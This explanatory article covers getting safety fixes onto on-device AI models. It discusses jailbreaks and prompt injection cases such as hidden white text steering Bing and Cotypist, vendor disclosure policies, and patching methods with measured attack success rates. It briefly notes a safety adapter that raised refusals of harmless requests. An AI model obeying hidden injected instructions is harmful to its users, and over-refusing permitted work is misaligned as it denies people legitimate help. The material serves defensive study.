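# Getting safety fixes to AI models that run on users' devices

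## What a safety fix is and why its delivery takes time

A safety fix for an AI model is a change that stops some unsafe or unintended behaviour, or makes it rarer. How soon the fix protects anyone depends a good deal on where the model runs. A cloud model runs on its operator's servers, and users reach it over the internet, as they do with ChatGPT. When the operator applies a fix on those servers, it usually reaches every user. An on-device model is a set of files on the user's phone or computer, and the device does the computing itself. After the vendor releases a fix, it protects users only once the new files reach their devices.

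Vendors have reasons to accept that delay. Google's *Gemini Nano*, a guide for Android developers, lists the usual ones: prompts stay on the device, features work without a connection, and developers pay less to run the model.

### The models and their parts

A language model takes in text and produces more text, one fragment at a time. Its output depends on its weights, billions of numbers that engineers usually call parameters. All of them are learned in training rather than written by a programmer.

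The weights usually come with two smaller parts, an adapter and a safety filter. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour without replacing the model. The most common kind is called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Chrome's proofreading feature, for instance, uses LoRA weights to specialise a general model for proofreading. A safety filter is software outside the model that blocks unsafe inputs before the model processes them, or unsafe outputs before the user sees them. The vendor can put a fix in any of these parts, or switch off the affected feature.

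Apple, Google and Microsoft all build on-device models into products that people already own. Apple's model handles the on-device work in Apple Intelligence, the company's set of AI features. It summarises notifications, polishes writing and pulls details such as dates out of text. Apple (2025) said the model had about 3 billion parameters and was not meant as a chatbot for general knowledge. The third generation, which Apple presented in June 2026, has two on-device models, one with 3 billion parameters and one with 20 billion for the most capable hardware. The larger one uses only 1 to 4 billion parameters at a time. Other companies' apps can also call Apple's model (Apple, *What's new in iOS 27*), so a flaw in the weights may affect an app whose developer has never worked on the model.

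On Android, Google's on-device model, Gemini Nano, summarises articles and conversations, proofreads and rewrites messages, and describes images. Apps send requests to AICore, a part of the operating system that holds the weights, adapters and filters for all of them, instead of carrying their own copies. In the Chrome browser, Gemini Nano summarises and proofreads text for websites and helps detect scams. According to Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025), Chrome tests the computer's graphics hardware and then downloads a larger or smaller variant, for example with 4 billion or 2 billion parameters. Two laptops with the same browser may therefore hold different weights, and a flaw in one variant may not behave the same way in the other.

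Microsoft's Phi Silica, a model that runs on Windows, drafts, summarises and rewrites text and turns it into tables. It began on Copilot+ PCs, which have a special chip for AI work, but Microsoft's *Phi Silica transparency note* now also covers ordinary PCs, where the model runs on the graphics processor. Developers who build on Phi Silica can set how strictly its filters treat violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm, so the filters can protect a user better in one app than in another on the same PC.

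### How a model flaw differs from a coding error

Most of what the software industry knows about fixes comes from ordinary security vulnerabilities, which can usually be traced to a specific place in the code. In SQL injection, an attack on websites that is nearly thirty years old, the fault is a line of code that puts whatever a visitor types into a form directly into a database command. A visitor can then type part of a command instead of a name, and the database will run it. A programmer fixes this by changing the line to use a parameterised query, which sends the typed text separately from the command, so the database never treats it as an instruction and the attack always fails.

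A model flaw is unsafe or unintended behaviour that comes from the model or its filters, not from an ordinary coding error. The idea is close to one that Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure for AI*, proposed because the standard definition of a vulnerability left too much out. They call a flaw any unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope that the designers defined. Their examples include biased outputs, which no attacker need provoke. (The software that loads and runs a model can of course have plain coding errors too, and programmers fix those in the plain way.)

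Two common attacks are jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the user gets a model to break its safety rules with a cleverly built input. In a prompt injection, someone other than the user places text in material the model will read, such as an email or a web page, and the text makes the model follow the attacker's instructions. The difference matters for updates because the victim of a prompt injection has good reason to want the fix, while a person who enjoys jailbreaking the model on their own laptop has a reason to delay it.

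A harmless prompt injection from 2023, described by Willison (2023) in *Prompt injection*, shows the mechanism. The academic Mark Riedl added a line to his profile page asking Bing, Microsoft's search engine, to mention that he was a time travel expert. The text was white on a white background, so human visitors didn't notice it. Bing's AI feature composed its answers by fetching web pages and pasting their text, including the hidden line, into the model's prompt. When asked about Riedl, it described him as a time travel expert.

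Prompt injection can succeed without a fault in any line of code. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why the fix for SQL injection does not carry over. Programmers can keep a database's instructions separate from its data, but a language model only predicts the next fragment of a run of text. Developers can mark some of the text as data, or train the model to prioritise its real instructions, but these measures add a distinction that is not built into the technology. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way parameterised queries eliminate SQL injection.

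Running a model on the user's device does not protect it from malicious instructions hidden in the content it processes. In June 2026 the browser company Brave published tests of one cloud product and one on-device product, and both followed instructions hidden in ordinary content. The on-device product, Cotypist, suggests the next words as its user types on a Mac. After processing a document with hidden instructions, it suggested "BANANA" in the middle of a sentence about the weather in London. Brave's *Indirect Prompt Injection remains a fundamental security challenge for AI* adds that local models may be worse at telling malicious instructions from genuine ones because they are generally less powerful. Brave judged the likely damage smaller in this case because Cotypist cannot act on its own and the user has to press a key to accept a suggestion.

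The result of an attack also depends partly on chance. *Google Docs AI Open to Prompt Injection Attacks* describes a test in which a Tom's Hardware reporter planted an instruction in a document and ran Google Docs' AI writing feature on it. One run changed the name of a biography's subject to Yahoo Serious, the name of a real film-maker, while another produced a half-accurate biography of the actual Yahoo Serious. A single run is therefore little evidence of how often an attack succeeds or whether a fix works. Testers have to run the attack many times before and after the fix and compare the success rates.

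Cattell and colleagues make a related point about spam filters. Everyone expects a spam filter to miss some messages, so a report of one missed email is nearly useless to the vendor, while a report of an easy way to get past the filter is valuable. Fixing a model is also less direct than fixing ordinary software, since the vendor may have to retrain the model, change its architecture or narrow its purpose.

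A vendor may release a sound fix that leaves some of the problem in place. Microsoft says Phi Silica's filters "mitigate but do not eliminate" the risk of jailbreaks and prompt injection. The value of a partial fix depends on who is trying to get around it. Suppose a filter blocks 95% of attempts and each attempt is independent. An attacker who tries 14 different wordings then has about an even chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.51), and one who tries 50 has a 92% chance. Real attempts are not independent, which can make matters worse because, as Willison points out, somebody will find a wording that works and probably share it.

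On-device models seem to be at a particular disadvantage here. David C advises operators to log inputs, outputs and failed actions, because an attacker usually needs several tries and the early ones may reveal the attack. The operator of a cloud model can keep such logs, but the vendor of an on-device model normally sees none of this data, since much of the reason for running the model on the device was to keep prompts there. An attacker can also practise on a private copy for as long as necessary.

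Fixes are still useful. Much of the harm comes from what the software around the model allows it to do, and ordinary code can limit that with certainty. If an email summariser cannot send mail, an injected instruction to forward the inbox will always fail, even if the model tries to follow it. But when the weakness is in the model's weights, the vendor should expect to ship a series of partial fixes over the life of the product, and each one has to be delivered to users' devices.

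### From the report to the last device

Model flaws are handled in much the same way as flaws in other software. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a US organisation that has coordinated vulnerability reports since 1988, divides the process into six phases in *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*. A researcher discovers a problem and reports it to the vendor. The vendor validates the report and ranks it against others, then develops and tests a remedy. The public learns of the problem and the remedy, and whoever runs the affected systems applies the remedy. The stages that matter to users are report, repair, release, installation, and publication of the details. Publication can come before installation, and for some devices it nearly always does.

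An invented flaw in a phone's on-device model shows how the intervals fit together.

| Date | Event | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | A researcher reports the flaw to the vendor | Repair time and disclosure window begin |
| 10 May | The vendor releases a fix | Repair time: 70 days |
| 13 May | Phone A installs the fix | Install time for A: 3 days |
| 9 June | The researcher publishes the details | Disclosure window: 100 days |
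| 21 June | Phone B installs the fix | Install time for B: 42 days |

Repair time is the time from the report of a flaw to the public release of a fix. Install time is the time from that release to the fix's installation on a given device, so each fix has one repair time but a separate install time for every device. The disclosure window is the period in which whoever found the flaw withholds the details so that it can be fixed.

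Phone A was safe 73 days after the report and phone B after 112. For its last 12 unprotected days, phone B ran a flawed model while anyone could read how to exploit it. A third phone, in a drawer or too old for the update, would never appear in the table at all. (Adding up such unprotected days over every device gives the exposure, in device-days.)

The dates in the example follow the rule of Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for vulnerabilities in widely used software. The team gives a vendor 90 days to fix a flaw before disclosing it, and if the fix comes in time, it allows a further 30 days for people to install it (Willis, 2025). If the vendor in the example had missed its 30 May deadline, the team would have published the details while no fix was available.

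Security people often call the time between release and installation the "patch gap". This period is risky because, as The Record notes, attackers already know about the flaw. Willis also describes an earlier delay, the "upstream patch gap", when one company has a fix ready but a second company has not yet put it into the product that people use. His examples are chips and their drivers. The same delay could affect any app maker that ships another company's model in its product. In both cases, the flaw remains on the user's device until the update is installed.

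A cloud operator can skip the installation stage. CERT/CC observes that the vendor of a hosted service both develops and deploys its software, so it can often put a fix straight onto its own machines. Had the invented flaw been in a cloud model, phones A and B would both have been safe on 10 May, whether or not anyone had opened the settings menu or had enough free storage. The operator still has to confirm the report, devise a remedy and test it, and hosting the model on a server doesn't make retraining faster. Some users can also miss the fix, chiefly the customers of developers who keep using a pinned version (a fixed, dated copy of a cloud model) after newer ones appear.

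For a long time, cloud companies also usually didn't publish the flaws they fixed, reasoning that customers didn't need to know because they had nothing to install. Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024) describes that custom and says the company will now assign public identifiers to flaws in its cloud services. Cattell and colleagues point out that users of a cloud model often cannot tell which version they are using, and that outsiders cannot reproduce the original problem once the operator has fixed it. Without disclosure, then, the operator may be the only one who can verify a fix that reaches every user at once.

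Fixes can also reach some on-device software quickly. CERT/CC's *Why We Wrote This Guide* lists app stores and hosted services among the channels that can often reach most customers quickly. It describes fixes as slower to reach traditional software, where somebody has to take action to install them. Fixes to an on-device model may come through either kind of channel, since the model's files can arrive with an operating system update, through an app store or through a browser's own updater.

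Two practical questions remain. The first is how soon users are protected after a flaw is reported. The release date doesn't answer this, because it marks only when phone A can start getting the fix. The second is what vendors should promise about how quickly they will repair a reported flaw, how they will get the repair onto devices, and how long they will keep sending updates (the support period). Vendors only partly control when devices install a fix, but they choose the length of the support period.

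## Receiving a report: which model flaws AI vendors accept

In the invented example, the vendor released a fix 70 days after the report. The vendor first needed an address for such reports and someone reading them who agreed that the behaviour was a flaw. Work on a repair starts only after the vendor accepts the report. Rejected reports have no repair time, so average repair times leave out the flaws that vendors declined to fix.

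Before accepting a report, the vendor's staff pass it to the right team, try to reproduce the behaviour, decide whether the flaw is "in scope" (a kind the company handles) and rate its severity. Each step is harder for a model flaw than for a coding error.

### Intake, reproduction and severity

Many companies take reports through a disclosure programme, which typically promises not to sue researchers who follow its rules. A bug bounty also pays them. Where a company has separate security and safety teams, a model flaw may not clearly belong to either. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, runs one bounty for security and another for safety, and may move a report from one to the other.

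Next, the vendor has to be able to reproduce the flaw. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, pays no bounty for a report with too little detail for its staff to do so. That is fair for a coding error, which the right steps will nearly always trigger, but a model flaw depends partly on chance, so the vendor needs to set how often it must occur. OpenAI's safety bounty requires prompt injections that hijack an AI agent to work at least 50% of the time.

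Whether an attack meets such a threshold depends partly on how many times the finder tries it. An attack that works 40% of the time has about a 37% chance of succeeding at least five times in ten runs, and so would seem to qualify, but its chance of succeeding at least 50 times in 100 runs is about 3%. The threshold is also a poor guide to harm. An email attack that works one time in five would fall below it, but would succeed on about 2,000 phones if 10,000 summarised the email.

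Severity is even harder to judge because the industry has no agreed scale. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, by the AI safety researchers Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), recounts how the US government cut off access to Claude Fable 5 in 2026, within days of its launch, over an alleged jailbreak. Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking the model to read code and fix the faults in it. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic was working on a shared rubric with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

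The draft that Anthropic published rates cyber jailbreaks from 0 to 4. Assessors score how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how little effort it needs and how easily an attacker could find it. They can raise the resulting level, for example if no fix is likely soon, but they can't lower it. If the attacker gains nothing over existing tools, the level is 0 regardless of the other scores.

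Anthropic did not design this scale for small on-device models, and it would fit them badly. A skilled attacker probably learns nothing new from a model with 3 billion parameters, so most jailbreaks of it would rate 0. A hidden instruction that makes the model misreport an email also gives the attacker no new expertise, but it can still harm the phone's owner. To rate that kind of flaw, a vendor would have to count the people exposed and estimate how long they will wait for the fix.

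### What 264 vendors accept

*Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) gives the broadest picture of which flaws vendors say they will accept. The team drew 264 companies from the product lists that Gartner, a market research firm, keeps for nine categories of AI product. They looked for each company's disclosure policy on its website, on bounty platforms and through search engines, and found 168 policies. The other 96 companies (36%) had no reporting channel that the team could find, and only 48 of the 264 (18%) explicitly mentioned AI risks.

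For those 48, the team split the passages about AI into 422 units and sorted them by theme. Two researchers independently coded a sample of 100 units and agreed closely (Cohen's kappa of 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement). The table shows how often the policies put some of the main types of flaw in or out of scope.

| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
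| Actions without authorisation | 8 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination (made-up statements) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The counts are small, and the paper's percentages for the harmful output and hallucination rows differ by about three points between its introduction and its detailed results. The shares above are calculated from the counts. A poster on the same study under a different title, *''Abuse risks are often inherent to product features''* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2026), has the same sample and headline percentages.

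Vendors are most willing to accept a flaw when their policies describe it by the security rule it breaks, such as a ban on accessing someone else's data. They are less willing when their policies describe it as a technique ("jailbreak") or a bad answer. The wording of a report may therefore matter a good deal. If a hidden instruction gets a phone's email summariser to reveal a private address, the finder would probably do better to report it as unauthorised access to data than as a way of manipulating the model.

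Piao and colleagues sort the vendors into three profiles:

- Proactive vendors (46) address AI flaws in their policies. Nine of them, including Google and Microsoft, actively invite reports and explain how they judge them. Another 29, including Apple, add AI products or types of flaw to an existing list with little explanation. The remaining eight direct AI flaws to a separate, unpaid channel. OpenAI was in this last group, before it opened its safety bounty in March 2026.
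- Silent vendors (115), including Samsung, have policies or platform listings of their own that never mention AI.
- Restrictive vendors (103) are mostly the 96 companies without any channel. Only seven explicitly refuse reports about AI.

A vendor may fix AI flaws even if its policy doesn't mention AI. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, doesn't cover AI in its policy, but it has fixed a prompt injection flaw that let attackers run code. The study covers what vendors publish, and the team did not submit test reports to see how vendors would respond.

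Apple, Google and Microsoft are all in the proactive group, which is encouraging for on-device models, but a proactive vendor may still exclude many flaws. SecurityWeek reported in October 2025 that Google's new AI bounty leaves out prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues, though Google encourages people to report them by other routes. A later survey of reporting forms counted three of Google's four categories of prompt attack as in scope, so whether an attack is in scope seems to depend on what it achieves.

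Flaws in a model are harder to report and fix when it runs inside another company's app. A person who sees a bad summary in an app may not know that the model belongs to Apple or Google, and the app's developer cannot retrain it. Piao and colleagues recommend that such developers either forward reports to the model's maker or say whose model they use and where to report its flaws.

### Do the reasons for excluding jailbreaks hold up?

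The policies most often exclude a flaw because it has no demonstrable security impact (eight cases), because the behaviour is expected of the model (seven) or because nobody can reproduce it consistently (five). Google adds that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that a complete fix may not be feasible. OpenAI has argued that such issues are a poor fit for a bounty because its engineers cannot fix them directly.

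The argument about the user's own session is reasonable for on-device models. Someone who gets a model on their own laptop to write something rude has harmed nobody else, and Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* exclude harmful uses that other tools already allow. The argument doesn't apply to prompt injection, where the user is the victim.

The lack of a complete fix is a weak reason to reject reports, because partial fixes help. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute Google's view that such problems need long-term work, and point to methods that can block a whole class of jailbreaks based on a few examples. OpenAI and Anthropic also pay for reports of certain jailbreaks, which they probably wouldn't do if the reports were useless. If reproducibility is a concern, a vendor can ask for a success rate.

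A better reason is that slight rewordings of one jailbreak could swamp a bounty team. A separate channel is a sensible answer if somebody reads the reports. Anthropic has an email address for jailbreaks, which its ordinary bounty excludes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the reporting tools inside Google's product and found a thumbs-down button, with no acknowledgement and no place to describe the method. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI (now SpaceXAI) about a jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. This was a single email, but it went to the address the company gives for such reports.

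Unpaid side channels matter because they receive reports of many of the problems that occur in practice. In a public database of AI incidents, Piao and colleagues found that discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the cases involving the vendors they studied. Only 5% of vendors accept reports of such problems. The database relies heavily on news stories, which probably inflates the 41% figure, but the mismatch is large.

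### Secrecy as a condition of reporting

OpenAI and Anthropic both run bounties for jailbreaks that extract help with biological or chemical weapons, but the terms can be narrow. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) took applications for three weeks and offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got the model to answer all ten of the program's test questions.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave mainly object that participants must sign nondisclosure agreements with no end date. Anthropic's terms forbid participants to reveal jailbreaks without the company's consent, even ones it has already fixed. OpenAI's terms cover every prompt, output, finding and message. It is also unclear whether participants may warn another company whose model is vulnerable to the same prompt.

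Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is much more open. It pays nothing, but anyone can take part without a nondisclosure agreement, publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and report the same jailbreak to other vendors. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains the difference, because Anthropic opened the cyber programme after the government suspended access to the model.

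They may be right, but the subject matter could also explain it. If a jailbreak produces instructions for making a pathogen, those instructions are still dangerous after the jailbreak stops working, whereas software makers can repair the holes that someone finds with a cyber jailbreak. Two programmes at one company aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

The strongest reason for secrecy is that criminals could use a jailbreak before the vendor has blocked it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this, and would let vendors keep full prompts and harmful outputs secret, but they object to a permanent ban on describing a finding in general terms. Anthropic itself aims, in most cases, to publish the flaws it finds in other organisations' software within 30 or 45 days. Vendors also limit who can take part in bug bounties. Anthropic says in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty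 program* (2025) that it made the bounty invite-only to give participants timely feedback. That justifies limiting the number of participants, but has no bearing on what they may say afterwards.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that avoiding liability is another motive. Legal scholars have warned that a developer's written record of a danger could later help plaintiffs prove negligence, so a company may prefer not to acknowledge a report. The incentive is real, but the evidence that it drives vendors' behaviour is circumstantial, because a vendor with too few staff to answer reports would look much the same to an outsider.

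Some secrecy is easier to justify when models run on users' devices, because a jailbreak that the vendor has "resolved" still works on every phone that hasn't installed the fix. But stopping a finder from warning other vendors also does more harm, because those vendors' fixes will be slow to reach users too.

### Proposals for a referee and a shared form

When a vendor rejects a report, the finder can usually only publish it or give up. Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, which Cattell and colleagues proposed in 2024, would add an independent referee. It builds on the model card, a document that describes what a model is for and how well it works. The vendor would extend the card with a statement of intent, preferably with measurable targets, and a statement of scope listing known faults it doesn't expect to fix within a year. For example, the maker of a malware detector might promise a false positive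 rate of 0.001, and a finder could then show that the real rate was higher.

The finder submits sample inputs and the outputs that the model should not have produced. The vendor checks whether the samples support the complaint, then whether the behaviour violates the card. It can also reject the report on statistical grounds, for instance because the finder picked the worst few outputs from thousands. The finder can appeal any rejection to a panel of independent experts, who can examine the vendor's confidential data without necessarily showing it to the finder.

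The obvious weakness is that the vendor writes the card. One sample scope statement in the proposal declares prompt injections out of scope for an unprotected model. The proposal limits the vendor's control somewhat by requiring the card to expand if many people use a model for something its maker never planned. Organisers tried the scheme at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2024, with model cards, statistical reports and a panel. The trial showed that the procedure can work, though a reluctant vendor might behave differently from one that has agreed to take part.

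One advantage of on-device models in this kind of appeal is that a panel could keep a phone with the old files on it and rerun the test months later, whereas a cloud operator's fix can remove the evidence.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a newer proposal about the report itself, compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. The number of fields ranged from seven on one OpenAI form to 53 on one from MITRE, a US research organisation. Developers said they needed to know the model, its version, how the user reached it and where the user was, but most forms ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to free text. Developers also rarely seem to share reports with competitors, so someone whose jailbreak works on five companies' models may have to fill in five forms.

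FLARE-AI is an open-source form that produces one standard report and can send it to several developers, coordinators and databases at once. It has six required fields and shows further questions only when they are relevant. Its designers have not yet measured whether it increases reporting or speeds up fixes, and developers are free to ignore it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would also grade jailbreaks, alert every affected company and publish how long the fixes took. FLARE-AI can already route reports to CERT/CC, which does similar work for ordinary vulnerabilities.

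### What a report on an on-device flaw should contain

The forms in that survey mostly suit cloud models. None of the kinds of information that Longpre and colleagues compared is specifically about the user's device or operating system, so a finder has to add those details. A good report on the invented flaw might look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Feature and model | Email summaries; on-device model version 4.2, smaller variant; default filter settings |
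| Device and system | Phone model C, operating system version 12.1 |
| Steps | Open the attached email, which contains hidden text, and ask for a summary |
| Trials and success rate | 124 of 200 runs followed the hidden text (62%); with the text removed, 0 of 200 gave the same result |
| Other models | 31 of 200 runs on a second vendor's phone (16%); no cloud models tested |
| Disclosure | Not public; second vendor informed on 1 March |

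The report needs the version numbers of both the model and the operating system because the two may update separately. It also needs the variant and the filter settings, since either can differ even when the version numbers match. If the device doesn't show a model version, the exact system version and the test date are the best substitute.

The number of trials determines how precise the success rate is. With 124 successes in 200 runs, the true rate probably lies between about 55% and 68%. With five successes in ten runs, it could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 24% to 76%, so the vendor could hardly tell later whether a partial fix had helped. The runs without the hidden text show that the model doesn't produce the bad summary anyway.

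The entry on other models affects who has to act. If the same text works on a second vendor's phone, that vendor needs the report too. If it works in several apps that share one model, the fault probably lies with the model's maker, and changing one app would leave the others exposed.

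## Choosing what to change: the model, an adapter, a filter or the feature

After accepting a report, the vendor's engineers must choose what to change. They can switch off the affected feature, add a filter rule, rewrite the model's built-in instructions, add a small trained component such as an adapter, or retrain the model and replace its weights. These options are listed roughly from fastest to slowest, and the download grows from a few kilobytes to several gigabytes. The faster fixes are cruder, so a vendor may sensibly ship one in the first week and replace it with a better one a month later.

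### Fixes that leave the model alone

Switching off the feature is the only fix that is sure to work, because it also stops attacks that nobody has reported. If a phone no longer summarises emails, hidden text in an email can't distort the summary. The vendor only has to send out a changed setting, and testers only need to confirm that no menu, shortcut or app can still start the feature. But the vendor must have already built in a remote switch, and all users lose the feature, including the great majority who would never have received a malicious email. Other features that run on the same weights still have the flaw.

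According to Android Authority, Chrome's settings let many users turn off and remove the browser's on-device model, after which the model no longer downloads or updates.

A filter rule is nearly as quick and keeps the feature running. The simplest kind is a list of blocked terms, which takes up a few kilobytes. Filters work best when the attack has a fixed form. For the invented email flaw, ordinary code could delete any text invisible to a human reader before passing the message to the model. This would remove white text on a white background, but not an instruction in plain view.

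Word lists do badly when meaning depends on context. *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches* (Murty, Manning and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from restaurant reviews, where calling the tacos "the bomb" is praise. A rule that replaces "bomb" with "good" handles that review but garbles a sentence about the authorities finding a bomb in the restaurant. The researchers also tried word-matching rules for corrections based on a general idea, such as counting a review as negative if it calls any food weird. These rules did no better than the uncorrected model, which was right 50% of the time. The study tested review sorting rather than safety, but a blocked-term list has the same weakness. Testers therefore need reworded attacks that the filter should stop and harmless requests containing blocked terms that it should let through.

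The built-in instructions are text that the vendor places before every request, telling the model how to behave. An update to them is also a few kilobytes at most, and can correct the tone or format of answers or a common mistake. They are much weaker against an attacker. In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) tested the instruction "Generate safe responses" on three models, taking 25 answers to each of a set of prompts known to draw toxic text. At least one answer was toxic for 97% to 99% of the prompts without the instruction, and for 83% to 90% with it. One generic sentence is a weak version of this fix. On three other models, which the team had trained to follow instructions even when they were unsafe, a safety instruction cut the success rate of harmful requests from about 70% to between 28% and 57%. Attackers who could adapt their wording still succeeded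 every time.

Instructions can also affect requests they weren't meant for. When Murty and colleagues simply inserted a written correction into the model's input, 36% of the answers changed in one set of cases where the correction did not apply.

### Patching a model like software

Arif and colleagues mainly wanted to test a stronger variant of the written instruction. A language model first turns each fragment of text into a list of numbers called an embedding. A written instruction can only use the embeddings of real words. The team's patch consists of 50 embeddings that match no words, with numbers chosen by training. For Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, the patch contains about 200,000 numbers, or 0.003% of the model's size. The software puts the patch in front of every request and leaves the model's weights unchanged, so removing the patch restores the old behaviour.

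To train the patch, the vendor needs a safer model to act as a teacher, but only its written answers, not its weights. Training has two stages:

1. The block starts as the embeddings of a short safety instruction. The teacher answers a set of prompts, and training adjusts the block until the old model tends to reproduce those answers, fragment by fragment.
2. The team pairs the teacher's answer to each prompt (labelled "preferred") with the unpatched model's answer (labelled "rejected"). Training then makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, a method called direct preference optimisation.

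In the second stage, training minimises this quantity for each pair:

loss = −log σ( β × [ log(p′(preferred) / p(preferred)) − log(p′(rejected) / p(rejected)) ] )

p is the probability that the unpatched model gives an answer, and p′ is the probability with the patch attached. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β is a tuning constant, set to 0.1. The loss falls when the patch makes the safe answer more likely and the unsafe one less likely. The first stage alone left toxicity close to its original level, while the second alone made the text safer but garbled.

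The team labelled the pairs of answers with automatic scorers. For toxicity, it used Perspective, a Google tool that rates text from 0 to 1, and kept a pair only if the preferred answer scored at most 0.5 and the two scores differed by more than 0.3. For harmful requests, it kept a pair only if a classifier called LlamaGuard-3 rated the teacher's answer safe and the other answer unsafe.

In the table, the toxic rate is the share of 120 prompts that drew at least one toxic answer in five tries, and MMLU is an exam-style test covering 57 subjects.

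| Model | Toxic rate, unpatched | Toxic rate, patched | Toxic rate, teacher | MMLU, unpatched | MMLU, patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 92.5% | 18.3% | 26.7% | 45.7% | 45.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 85.8% | 23.3% | 17.5% | 66.0% | 65.9% |
| Aya-23-8B | 88.3% | 1.7% | 7.5% | 49.4% | 44.0% |

The two Llama models kept nearly all their ordinary ability. Aya-23 lost more than five points overall, and its score on computer security questions dropped from 66% to 52%. The exact size of the safety gain is uncertain, because the paper's figures for the patched Llama-2 range from 12.5% to 43% across experiments, though all are far below the unpatched rate.

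In tests on Llama-2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B, a patch against gender bias cut the share of sentences with gendered words from about 30% to 1% or less. Another patch cut the success rate of harmful requests from about 70% to zero on Gemma2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. All these models have at least 7 billion parameters, so we can only guess how the method would affect a phone model with 3 billion.

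The team tested three adaptive attacks. In one, a second model rewrote each request after a refusal. Another added a string of characters chosen to break the model's defences, and the third used published jailbreak templates. All three succeeded every time on the unpatched models and never on the patched ones. However, the rewriting model got only five tries per request, and the character-string attack was a simplified version. The team leaves stronger attacks as an open question.

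A similar defence did much worse against a stronger attack. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens*, trained five embeddings to make models ignore instructions hidden in documents. In their largest test, handwritten attacks succeeded 0.24% of the time, compared with more than 11% under simpler defences such as warning the model in words. Attacks optimised by computer against the model still succeeded 48.8% of the time, down from 95.2%. Such optimisation generally requires the model's weights, which an attacker may be able to copy from a phone, so 48.8% is probably the better guide for on-device models.

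### What the patch really saves

Arif and colleagues trained a patch for Llama-2-7B on 1,079 examples in about 1.7 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour). By their figures, training the full safer model took 24,576 examples and about 96 GPU-hours. The patch takes up 4.71 MB and the full model about 13 GB.

The larger training figures are for making the teacher, which the patch also needs, so the patch saves training only if a safe enough model already exists. That model can come from another family. The patched Llama-2 had a toxic rate of 5% with a Llama-3 teacher, compared with 18.3% when the teacher was a safer version of Llama-2. A phone vendor could presumably use its own cloud model as the teacher.

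The download comparison also favors the patch. The teacher was Llama-2 with only 160 million extra trained numbers. At two bytes each, those numbers would make an adapter of about 320 MB, which a vendor could ship instead of 13 GB. The smallest LoRA adapter that Arif and colleagues tried had 2.5 million numbers, or about 5 MB by the same arithmetic, and reduced toxicity as much as the patch did. It took 2.0 hours to train, compared with 1.7 for the patch. The patch's clearest advantage over that adapter was speed in use, since the patch slowed the model by 2.5% and the adapter slowed it by 22.5%.

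### Adapters and new weights

An adapter acts inside the model's layers, so it can change behaviour more deeply than a prefix. The team's larger LoRA adapter cut toxicity by 73%, compared with 69% for the patch. An adapter also suits a flaw in one feature. If each feature has its own adapter, as in Google's *On-device GenAI in Chrome, Chromebook Plus, and Pixel Watch with LiteRT-LM*, a vendor could repair the summariser without changing the proofreader. Apple has put safety training into such adapters, according to a passage Durner quotes in *Adapters in Apple Intelligence*.

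The main weakness of an adapter is that it works only with the model version it was trained for. Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training*, a guide for outside developers, says an adapter is about 160 MB. It tells developers to train a new one for each version of the toolkit and test each for quality and safety. In *Adapter Training Toolkit*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, an adapter user asked for the next version and learned that Apple no longer supports custom adapters as of its version 27 systems.

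Several groups have tried to avoid this repeated training. *TRACE* (2026) describes a safety patch that a provider trains once and then adds to any customised copy of the same base model. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) use no training. They run harmful and harmless prompts through a safe model and calculate a direction v from the average difference between its internal states. They then strengthen each chosen weight matrix W along that direction by adding λv(vᵀW), where λ sets the strength. Finding the direction took one or two minutes on one graphics processor for models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, which is close to the size of models that run on phones.

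Customised copies of one small Llama model scored an average of 4.9 points lower on safety than the original. The adapter raised their average by 8.5 points, with little change in ordinary ability or refusals of harmless requests. On a family of Qwen models, the safety gains came with a greater loss of ordinary ability and more refusals of harmless requests. Han and Takahashi did not test optimised jailbreaks.

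Retraining the model and replacing its weights can fix the most faults, including those that appear in many features at once. It also requires the most testing, because every feature, adapter and app that uses the model may behave differently afterwards. Apple says its larger on-device model loads a different subset of its weights depending on the request, so testers need a wide range of requests to exercise all of them.

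### One million downloads

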